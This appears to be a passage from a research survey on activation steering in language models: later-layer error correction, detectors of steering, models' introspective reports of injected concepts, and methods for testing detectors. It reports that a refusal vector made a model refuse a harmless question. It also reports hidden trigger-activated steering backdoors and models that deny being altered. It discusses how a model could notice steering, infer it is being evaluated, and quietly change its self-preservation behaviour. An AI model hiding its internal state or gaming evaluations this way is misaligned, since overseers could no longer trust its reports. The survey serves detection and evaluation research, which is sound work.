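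To have the same effect, the activation also had to move roughly 5% further along a mixture of two concept directions than along either direction alone, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. Mixing random directions made almost no difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same pattern in five other models and interpret it as error correction that spares meaningful directions. They acknowledge that the later layers might instead be moving small off-manifold changes back towards a manifold.

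A linear analysis supports the same conclusion. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, approximated each layer of Llama 3.1 8B by a linear map and combined the maps for all 32 layers. The combined map had an effective rank of only 6.7, out of 4,096 directions. An effective rank of four, for example, would mean the final change was as concentrated as if four directions contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training is largely responsible for the narrowing. However, the approximation holds only for small changes, and steering often makes large ones.

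Distance at the edited layer poorly predicts distance at later layers, because a small edit along a direction to which those layers are sensitive can affect them more than a large edit along a direction they suppress.

### Attracting basins

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mentioned earlier for its finding that layers correct some perturbations, follows whole curves of activations through the network. The researchers start with an activation x and draw a circle through it:

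γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is the direction of x, u is a unit vector perpendicular to x, and θ is the angle from x. Every point on the circle has the same length. The researchers pass these points through several layers and measure how much neighbouring points spread apart. A basin is a region where they spread less than in the surrounding regions, so an error there grows less.

When the circle passed through two natural activations from different texts, each usually had its own basin, separated by a barrier where spreading was greater. Pairs of synthetic activations usually shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in all three models tested.

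Some of the synthetic activations were random draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, so a Mahalanobis score would barely separate the two groups. But natural activations usually became slightly longer as they passed through a later layer, while synthetic ones often became shorter. In Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold on this change in length separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 18, but only 0.56 at layer 31. The test did not include steered activations, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

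The evidence for error correction comes from the same measure. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth in length approached that of natural ones. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* interprets this as movement into a more natural region. However, growth in length is only one property, and it could return to normal without the activation recovering the information it originally carried. The activation could also settle in a natural region that is wrong for the prompt.

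### Steering into another basin

Refusal steering shows how this can happen. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers found two basins along a difference-of-means refusal vector, one containing activations from helpful answers and the other from refusals. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the activation at the answer's first token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the unedited activations at later tokens also tended to fall in the refusal basin.

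One explanation is that the model had begun with the words of a refusal, so it continued as it would in any refusal. A detector that scored only the later tokens might find nothing unusual, even though the model was plainly wrong to refuse a harmless question. This example covers only one question, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

In a larger test, the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. They compared fixed steering strengths with an adaptive method that chose a strength for each activation to move it into the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese or from another language, on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either.

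| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other language | Web: Chinese | Web: other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for a basin helped, especially on web pages, which the researchers had not used for tuning. This is evidence that the basins affect the model's output and are not just a feature of the measurement. But the gain over a tuned fixed strength was small, and the test checked only the next token's language, so a model that produced nonsense in Chinese would have scored perfectly.

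If steering moves activations between basins, a successfully steered activation may end up far from the unsteered one but close to natural activations from another kind of text. Its distance from the unsteered run could then grow through the layers while its distance from natural activations in general shrinks.

### Does successful steering recreate a natural state?

Even if a steered activation lands near natural ones, it may not match the state the model normally uses for the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this in two settings, converting verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English to Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B.

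Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a question. In the translation task, a correct prompt might pair "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", while the shuffled version would swap the two answers. The researchers tried to make the model answer shuffled prompts correctly using function vectors, which come from averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over correct prompts rather than from a difference of means.

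Each edit was scored by how much it increased the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. The reference edit replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, while the other edits changed the activation at only one layer. The reference edit made the model prefer the correct answer on all 64 test prompts, and gains were scaled so that its average was 1.

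| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the same length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

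"Natural size" is the distance between the activations from the correct and shuffled prompts. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times the median natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering worked at full strength but did almost nothing at natural size. Inserting the model's own activation from the correct prompt also did almost nothing. The steering effect depended on using the right vector in Llama, but several other meaningful directions worked at least as well in Qwen.

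The ratios of 77 and 26 do not measure how far the steered activations lay outside the typical region. The natural distance between the correct and shuffled prompts is small because they contain the same words and differ only in how the examples are paired. Much of each ratio is also due to the steering strength, which was 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. At a strength of 1, the ratios would have been about 5 and 2.6.

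The choice of layer may also explain why the natural activation did so little. The researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8 but built them from attention heads in later layers. If those heads are what bring information about the task to the last token, the earlier layer may have contained little to transplant. Shih and colleagues accept that the relevant state could form later or be spread over several activations.

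In a separate experiment, they edited a genuine state. They trained a Qwen model to track the state of a puzzle and write it down after each move, then changed its internal record of one state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one puzzle and 91% on another, compared with about 2% after equally complex random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had not just supplied an answer.

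One study found no sign that function vectors quickly create a state that persists after the vector is removed. In 14 cases, researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector at layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama. However, the layers in between may already have removed part of the vector. If they had removed 30%, subtracting the full vector would leave a change of 30% in the opposite direction, which could itself disrupt the answer.

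The results show that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at the edited layer, but not that such steering is unreliable. The researchers chose settings where steering worked well and did not measure fluency, lost capability or side effects. In a further test, they changed which of two labels stood for the correct answer. The unsteered models usually followed the new rule, but the effect of steering did not switch with it. This suggests that steering tested with one answer format could push a model towards the wrong answer in another.

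### Following a score across layers

A detector could apply a site score at several layers after the edit and record whether it falls, stays level or rises. The detector would need reference activations for every layer it checks. In a model with eight billion weights and 32 layers, computing a full Mahalanobis distance at every layer would add about 7% to the computation per token. A full nearest-neighbour search through 100,000 activations per layer would need more computation than the model itself. Measuring how much the activation's length grows takes almost no computation.

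Another option is to run the model twice, with and without steering, and measure δ at each layer. Both runs must process the same text, because if each generated its own answer, the answers would soon diverge and δ would also reflect the difference in wording. The second run roughly doubles the computation, although the unsteered model can process a finished answer in one pass. The method also requires an unedited copy of the model, which someone looking for hidden steering may not have.

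Steering is supposed to change something, so a large δ is not necessarily a warning sign. A third run, with a prompt that asks for the same behaviour, would help show whether the steered activations are approaching those of a natural run that behaves as intended. A wrongly steered refusal could still pass this check, since it may look just like a prompted one.

### Why a falling score is hard to interpret

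Natural activations usually grow longer through the network, so the relative size of a steering change can shrink even if no later layer corrects it. For example, if steering adds a change of length 5 to an activation of length 10, and the activation then grows to length 40, the unaltered change falls from 50% to 12.5% of the activation's length. Dividing by the natural spread at each layer makes scores easier to compare, but that spread differs between models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that activation lengths varied much more in Gemma than in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen.

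Each layer normalises its input before using it, so when a very high strength makes the steering vector dominate that input, the layer's update approaches a constant. Doubling an already extreme strength doubles the distance at the edited layer but may barely change what later layers compute. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the limit that next-token probabilities approach as strength increases.

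Self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for damage to earlier ones, can also lower the score. A lower score may therefore mean that the model has recovered from a harmful edit, that it has cancelled the intended effect, or that the effect has moved into other directions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering at an early layer did not simply reproduce the steering directions trained for later layers, so a monitor that tracks one fixed direction could miss the effect.

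A model can also recover in the text it writes while it is still being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics as they answered questions. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, while four smaller models did so in under 1%. The model may be reacting partly to the off-topic words it has already written. Because this recovery happens over many tokens, a score that follows one token through the layers would not capture it.

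### A direct test on hidden steering

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests a multi-layer detector on models whose code secretly adds a steering vector when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector computes the cosine similarity between activations at each pair of neighbouring layers. An isolation forest, an algorithm that flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, learns the usual pattern of these similarities from clean runs. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation gives a cosine similarity of about 0.89 between the original and edited activations.

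In BLIP, a model that matches images with text, the detector caught 92.4% of 1,500 steered runs, with a false positive rate of 9.9%. In Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 runs that the hidden code steered towards refusal, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. The clean Qwen prompts did not contain the trigger word, so the word itself may have contributed to the result. Running the same prompts through an unedited model would be a fairer control. The researchers also warn that smaller edits spread over several layers could weaken the signal.

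These figures measure how well the detector recognises an edit, not how well it separates sound steered answers from unreliable ones. Liu and Chen came closer to testing the latter when they scored later activations for signs of planted pathways, but they did not test ordinary failures such as incoherence or unwanted refusals. No published study appears to have tested whether a multi-layer score or a paired run can predict those failures among answers steered at the same strength.

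## Whether a model can report that it is being steered

The detectors described so far all need access to the model's activations, and most also need a collection of natural activations for comparison. Asking the model whether something has interfered with it requires neither.

When a steered model reports whether it is being steered, it produces that report with the same altered computation that produces its other answers. Steering can change how the model arrives at the report, whereas it changes only the input to a Mahalanobis distance, not the formula.

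These reports usually address only one of the three questions a detector can be used to answer, which is whether someone edited the activations. Whether the model's behaviour has become unreliable is a separate question. For example, a steered cooking assistant might correctly report an injected thought about garlic and still give a sound recipe, or deny any interference and get the oven temperature wrong.

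### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected known concepts into the activations of Anthropic's models and compared these concepts with what the models reported. The best-performing models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the test on open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, with 500 concepts. To make a vector for "bread", the researchers take the activation at the last token of "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half the trials. They then add the vector at layer 37 of 62 and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

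Another language model scores the answers. It counts a detection when the answer is coherent and claims to notice an injected thought, so gibberish is a miss, and it counts an identification when the answer names the right concept. A trial counts as both only if the claim does not come after the concept word, because a model that the vector had pushed into writing about bread could otherwise infer the injection from its own text.

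Gemma detected the injection in 38% of trials on average, with no false positives in trials without one. The detection rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts, including garlic, and zero for 63, including silk and mirrors. In one trial with the mirrors vector, the model reported detecting nothing and then wrote about the limits of self-perception, so the vector seems to have influenced what it wrote without leading it to report an injection.

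The absence of false positives also depended on the prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and found that some other numbers led the model to make things up. For example, "Trial 30" reliably produced claims about apples. When they asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without explaining injection, false positives rose and detection fell. This prompt is closer to what a user with no particular reason to suspect steering would ask.

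### The role of preference training

Before its chat training, Gemma could not distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one. It reported detecting a thought in 42% of trials without an injection and in about the same share of trials with one.

The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B published copies of the model from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the ability appeared. It was still absent after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

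The researchers then started from the supervised model and trained it further in several ways on 5,000 such pairs.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the preferences randomly swapped | +0.6 points |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 points |

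Training on the contrast between better and worse answers therefore matters more than training on good answers. The topic of the data seems to matter little, since removing any one type, such as code or safety, left the ability in place. The researchers don't know why preference training has this effect. It gave the base version of Gemma an advantage of only 4.6 points, compared with 38 for the released chat model.

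### Is it only a bias towards "yes"?

A lack of false positives in uninjected trials does not rule out the simpler explanation that the injection itself pushes the model towards answering "yes" to any question.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that injecting a concept can bias Llama 3.1 8B toward "yes", even on unrelated questions. They asked the model either whether it had detected a thought or a question whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With a strong injection at the first layer, the logit for "yes" rose relative to "no" by 3.19 on the first question and 3.22 on the second. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias in the same model.

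*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers evidence that Gemma is different. If detection came from one direction that promotes "yes", a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and steered with the difference and with its negative. Both triggered detection in 23% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3% for pairs of rarely detected concepts. This rules out a simple linear push towards "yes", but a large disturbance in any direction might still make a model more agreeable.

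Control questions address that possibility more directly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little general bias towards "yes" in Qwen3 235B, but questions closer to the experiment produced false claims. At one setting, the steered model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these false claims. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had.

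Asking the model where the injection is avoids the problem, because a push towards "yes" doesn't favour any location. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, even though its yes-or-no answers were uninformative. The method worked only for injections in the early layers.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added "none" as a possible answer. They tested six ways of labelling ten positions, and the table shows the averages.

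| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the result. But the researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best, and the results depended heavily on the labels. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama gave false positives in 87% of clean trials, where the correct answer was "none".

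### Noticing something unusual

These tests show that some models can use information about an edit but often can't identify it. When Qwen3 235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then largely guesses at the content.

A model may also be unable to distinguish an edit to its activations from an unusual prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often described this as an injected thought. They still could not distinguish the two when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a separate answer. If used to detect steering, such a model would raise false alarms on strange prompts, much as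 a distance score does on random characters.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model can also answer "no" when asked about an injection, even though its activations contain a clear signal of it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed an earlier part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. But when the researchers decoded activations at later layers as if they were the final output, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%. The last two or three layers then suppressed it.

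Giving the model a document on how it might detect injections raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only to 0.8%. But the same document cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that helps one model can make another less accurate.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces part of this suppression in Gemma. Many features just after the injection each respond weakly to the disturbance, and together they turn down a smaller set of "gate" features in later layers. These gates otherwise push the model to say "no". When the researchers restored the strongest gates to their unsteered values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Zou and colleagues found attention heads with a similar role in the ten-position task. Resetting those heads suppressed the report even when other heads still supplied the location.

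Refusal training seems to be part of why models fail to report steering, perhaps because it teaches them to deny having thoughts. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma's activations raised detection from 11% to 64% at a lower steering strength, while false positives rose from zero to 7%. Adding a refusal vector, as the cooking company does, might therefore make a model less likely to report being steered.

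An outside detector can find alterations that a model fails to report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is no better than guessing. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, recognised the alterations with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. The probe had labelled examples to learn from, unlike the models, but the comparison shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that its activations were not altered.

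### Training models to detect steering

Fine-tuning can make these reports much more reliable. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 500 concepts. During training, each concept's steering vector was added about two-thirds of the way through the network, at the last token of the prompt, and the model learned to name the concept. The training also included clean prompts, prompts that suggested the wrong concept, and random vectors.

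The table shows detection rates on 121 new concepts. The last column comes from a separate test, discussed below, that measured how often steering made a model give a particular wrong answer.

| Model | Detection: before → after training | Steered to the wrong answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8% → 95.5% | 21% → 35% |
| QwQ 32B | 6% → 95% | not given |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 91% | 14% → 40% |
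| Llama 3 70B | 2% → 87% | not given |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 85.5% | 24% → 29% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% → 50% | 33% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% → 43% | 33% → 43% |

The best model also named the right concept in 71% of cases. None of the models gave a false positive in the main test's 125 clean trials. If those trials were independent, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. In a separate comparison of token positions, Gemma's false positive rate was 4% to 6%. When Rivera and Africa trained Gemma on injections a quarter of the way through the network, it reported an injection every time, whether or not there was one.

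Detection carried over to vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors. Weight vectors from logistic regression had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the difference-of-means vectors, and Gemma detected 91% of them. Vectors from principal component analysis had a similarity of 0.29, and Gemma detected 1% of them.

The trained models are therefore not general detectors of edits. They were trained to answer "no" when a random vector was added, although that is also an edit, and Gemma did so 94% of the time. They would probably not report a hidden edit in an unfamiliar direction.

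### How the trained detector works

Rivera and Africa begin with the best test for a known steering vector v when activations are Gaussian:

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ(x))

Here h′ is the activation to be tested, μ(x) is the normal activation for prompt x, and Σ is the covariance of natural variation. This extends the earlier test along a known direction to correlated activations. The gap between the average scores with and without steering, in standard deviations, is

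α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Detection should therefore rise quickly once the strength α passes some threshold. In Gemma, it rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. This is only weak support for the theory, because many other kinds of detector would show the same pattern.

The researchers also tracked the change from each injection across layers. They averaged the changes at Gemma's last layer over many training concepts to get a "detection direction". For new concepts, the change had a cosine similarity with this direction of about 0.2 at the injection layer and about 0.75 at the last layer. The changes caused by different vectors thus gradually turn towards one shared direction, which the model can then use to report the injection.

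To check this, they fitted a formula that predicts the final change from the injected vector:

Δ = Av + b

where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. The prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real change for new concepts, compared with 0.44 for simply rescaling v. The more important result came from adding the predicted change directly at the last layer. This gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from ordinary steering, while the original vector gave only 0.326. No small group of attention heads was necessary for detection.

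Before fine-tuning, the model transforms injected vectors in a similarly predictable way but towards a different direction. Adding the change predicted for that earlier model to the fine-tuned model did not trigger a report. Fine-tuning seems to have redirected an existing process.

### Noticing without resisting

Rivera and Africa tested whether a model that can detect steering discounts its effects. They steered five of the models towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions. All five gave the chosen wrong answer more often after detection training, as the table shows.

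Part of the increase arose because strong steering often reduced the original models to gibberish, which did not count as the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and was often wrong. A fluent wrong answer may be worse for a user, because gibberish is a visible warning.

They also gave 100 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 32B while adding a vector that promotes compliance. At the highest strength, the original model complied with 19% and the detection-trained one with 55%. Most of this gap existed before steering, when the rates were 1% and 23%, so detection training had weakened the model's refusals in general.

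The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 13%, and Gemma had the largest increase in steered wrong answers. The experiment did not include models fine-tuned for equally long on something else, so it can't show whether the models became easier to steer because they learned to detect steering or because of this kind of fine-tuning. It also measured only the answers, so it doesn't show whether the models noticed the vectors that misled them. But the results don't support the idea that being able to detect steering protects a model from it.

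Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal a model uses to report steering doesn't feed back into the computation that produces its answer. If so, the model would need separate training to resist steering, such as being rewarded for correct answers while it is steered.

### Why a model may not warn its user

A model's warning is useful only if the model detects the edit, reports it accurately while steered, and does so when its behaviour is going wrong. The studies above mostly test the first two conditions, by checking the model's reports against whether an injection took place, not against whether its other answers were sound.

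*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) comes closer to the third, using a vector that earlier researchers derived from descriptions of pain. In one test, Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness vector. But when Ferrara asked the model about its state after steered tasks, it did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials.

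"Pain" may be a poor name for what the vector does. In smaller models it produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain. A poor name cannot explain the whole result, because the released version of Qwen2.5 32B also denied that anything had changed. Keeping the vector active during the question did not help much. At the strength the earlier researchers had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

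The information was available inside the models. A linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy, and smaller models trained to report the vector did so on every new task. Without that training, their users would have seen a harmful change in behaviour with no warning.

Strong steering can also make the report incoherent. Lederman and Mahowald exclude incoherent answers from their detection rates, whereas *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts them as misses, so the rates are not directly comparable. A user needs the warning most when the model is breaking down, so excluding those cases makes self-report look more useful than it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends using these reports only as an auxiliary signal in safety-critical settings.

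### Evaluations that assume steering is invisible

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to suppress its evaluation awareness. This barely changed the model's self-preservation score, and the researchers took this as evidence that recognising the test had not led the model to hide self-preservation. Steering the opposite way lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%.

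That inference assumes the model does not react to the steering itself. A model that noticed the edit could infer that it was being tested, which would bring back the awareness the evaluators were trying to remove. It could also change its behaviour without mentioning the edit.

There is no direct evidence that models' ability to detect steering has distorted an evaluation. Untrained models miss most injections, and the detection studies mainly used vectors for concepts such as bread, not for evaluation awareness. But training each of Rivera and Africa's models to detect steering took only about four hours on one GPU, so evaluators can't assume future models will lack this ability.

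Evaluators could check whether a model notices steering by asking it about interference in separate runs, using the same vector, layer and strength as in the evaluation. Control vectors like those Anthropic used with Mythos 5 could help show whether noticing an edit alone changes behaviour. Random vectors would be poor controls because the trained models largely ignored them. If the model denies any interference, evaluators should still look for a signal in its later layers, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did.

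## Testing a detector: labels, thresholds and false positives

Researchers often test outside detectors the way they test self-reports, by checking whether the detectors can distinguish steered runs from unsteered ones. But a detector can do this perfectly and still not help an operator decide which steered answers to trust, for example if it gives every steered run the same score.

Mixing steering strengths in a test can inflate a detector's AUROC, even if the answers are labelled good or bad. Suppose a test has 100 answers at a low strength, of which 5 are bad, and 100 at a high strength, of which 80 are bad. A detector that only outputs the steering strength has an AUROC of 0.88 across all 200 answers. At either strength alone, it gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

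A distance score also depends on what the network has learned to represent. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag photographs of dogs. The AUROC was only 0.54, because the network had learned few features that separate dogs from cats.

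In larger classifiers, Li and colleagues kept only the principal components that best separated the familiar images from one unfamiliar collection. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but components chosen for one collection made the distance worse at detecting images from other collections. A steering detector tuned on one vector could fail on another in the same way, so it needs to be tested on vectors not used for tuning.

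### A test of reliability

A better test would have six steps:

1. Choose steering vectors for several behaviours, and several strengths for each, from too weak to matter to strong enough to break the text.
2. Add random directions as controls.
3. Add unsteered runs on unusual but acceptable inputs, such as rare languages, code, very long documents and topics missing from the reference text.
4. Label every answer for incoherence, lost capability, side effects and failed or reversed control, without looking at the detector's scores.
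5. Set the threshold on one group of prompts and vectors, and measure performance on another.
6. Report the results separately for each vector and strength, and the false positive rate separately for each kind of unusual input.

Random vectors help show whether a detector responds to edits or to unreliable answers. A detector of edits should flag steering with either kind of vector, while a detector of unreliable answers should mostly ignore random vectors at strengths where they do no damage, as in Bodin and colleagues' tests.

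The unusual inputs test for a different kind of false alarm. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) included such a check in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, which tested monitors that read whole conversations. They trained the monitors on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, including extreme sycophancy and lying about failed tool calls, then measured how many cases the monitors caught. Combining a trained safety classifier with a Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how unexpected the text was raised the average share of cases caught from 39% to 45%.

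Feng and colleagues set thresholds using safe conversations like those in the training data, for example so that a monitor flags 1% of them. The monitor may flag a different share of other safe conversations, so they also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. A detector of unusual inputs might flag these because of the language alone.

False alarms of this kind occur in practice. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that look for malicious instructions hidden in text. On legal text, the detectors still caught nearly all the attacks but blocked more legitimate queries. Reformatting a text without changing its request also raised false alarms.

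One remedy is to set the threshold on harmless but unusual data. *USAD* (2026) did this for a detector of adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The detector caught over 99% of adversarial batches with a threshold that at most 1% of batches of newly collected ordinary photographs exceeded. Scoring a whole batch is easier than scoring one image, so a detector that judges single answers may miss more at the same false-alarm rate.

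### Labelling answers independently of the score

The labels can be wrong too. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) audited vectors meant to make models less sycophantic. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was right and one in which the user was wrong. They measured in two ways how strongly Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite favoured the correct answer.

When the user was wrong, steering made both models favour the correct answer more, on both measures. But when the user was right, it made the model favour the correct answer less in three of the four combinations of model and measure. The vector may simply have made the models disagree with the user. If the test had included only mistaken users, this behaviour would have looked like a success.

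Internal scores can also improve without the answers getting better. Human raters found that steering raised DeepSeek's share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points. In Qwen the gain was under 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance, even though steering had made the model favour the correct choices more.

Three people rated 1,368 answers in this study and agreed almost perfectly. An automatic judge based on Gemma 3 27B did much worse, with an average F1 score of 0.56 when the researchers had required 0.80. F1 accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels, and a perfect match scores 1. All but one of the answers were coherent, so the study barely tested how well such a judge recognises broken text.

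If a judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, they move the measured AUROC towards 0.5. If the judge and the detector both react to something harmless, such as an odd writing style, the mistakes can make the detector look better than it is. Checking a sample of the judge's labels against human ratings would reveal either problem.

### Matching controls by their effect on the output

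A random direction of the same length as a steering vector may be too weak a control, because later layers are much less sensitive to most random directions. *SteerCheck* therefore matches vectors by how much they change the model's output on neutral prompts:

κ = average over neutral prompts x of KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_steered(·|x))

Here p is the unedited model's output distribution and p_steered is the steered model's. KL is the average, over the unedited model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output was before steering than after. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29%, KL is about 0.1. The researchers searched for the strength that gave each vector a κ between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. They searched using only neutral prompts, so they could not tune the strength to improve the behaviour they were testing.

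For small edits,

κ ≈ ½ · α² · vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small change in each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.2, a strength of 1 gives a κ of 0.1. If it is 0.002, the same κ requires a strength of 10. The change in a behaviour score s is then approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction that raises the score fastest. With κ fixed, a vector has a large effect on the behaviour only if it points towards ∇s more than its general effect on the output would suggest.

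Matching by κ complicates detector tests because two vectors with equal effects on the output can have very different lengths. In the example above, if both vectors have length one, the second moves the activation ten times as far, so a distance score might flag only that one. If their lengths were matched instead, the two vectors would disturb the output by very different amounts. A thorough test would therefore include some controls matched by κ and others matched by length.

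Luo, Liang and Xuan compared a difference-of-means steering vector in Qwen3-14B with 960 controls of three kinds. Some were random directions, and others were random mixtures of the eight main directions of natural variation. The rest were computed from the original example pairs, but with the positive answer in each pair chosen at random. The steering vector shifted the average preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 logits.

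| Control | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls that beat the steering vector | Controls with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Mixture of eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Pairs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

Steering in unrestricted random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect, so some of that effect may come from disturbing the model in almost any direction. Most of it depends on direction, since reversing the vector changed the effect to −3.90.

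Flipped pairs are imperfect controls because, if the examples all differ in similar ways, flipping some of them often produces a vector close to the original or to its reverse. All four controls that beat the steering vector had a cosine similarity to it above 0.80. Flagging one of these controls might be correct, so a test should record how closely each control resembles the steering vector.

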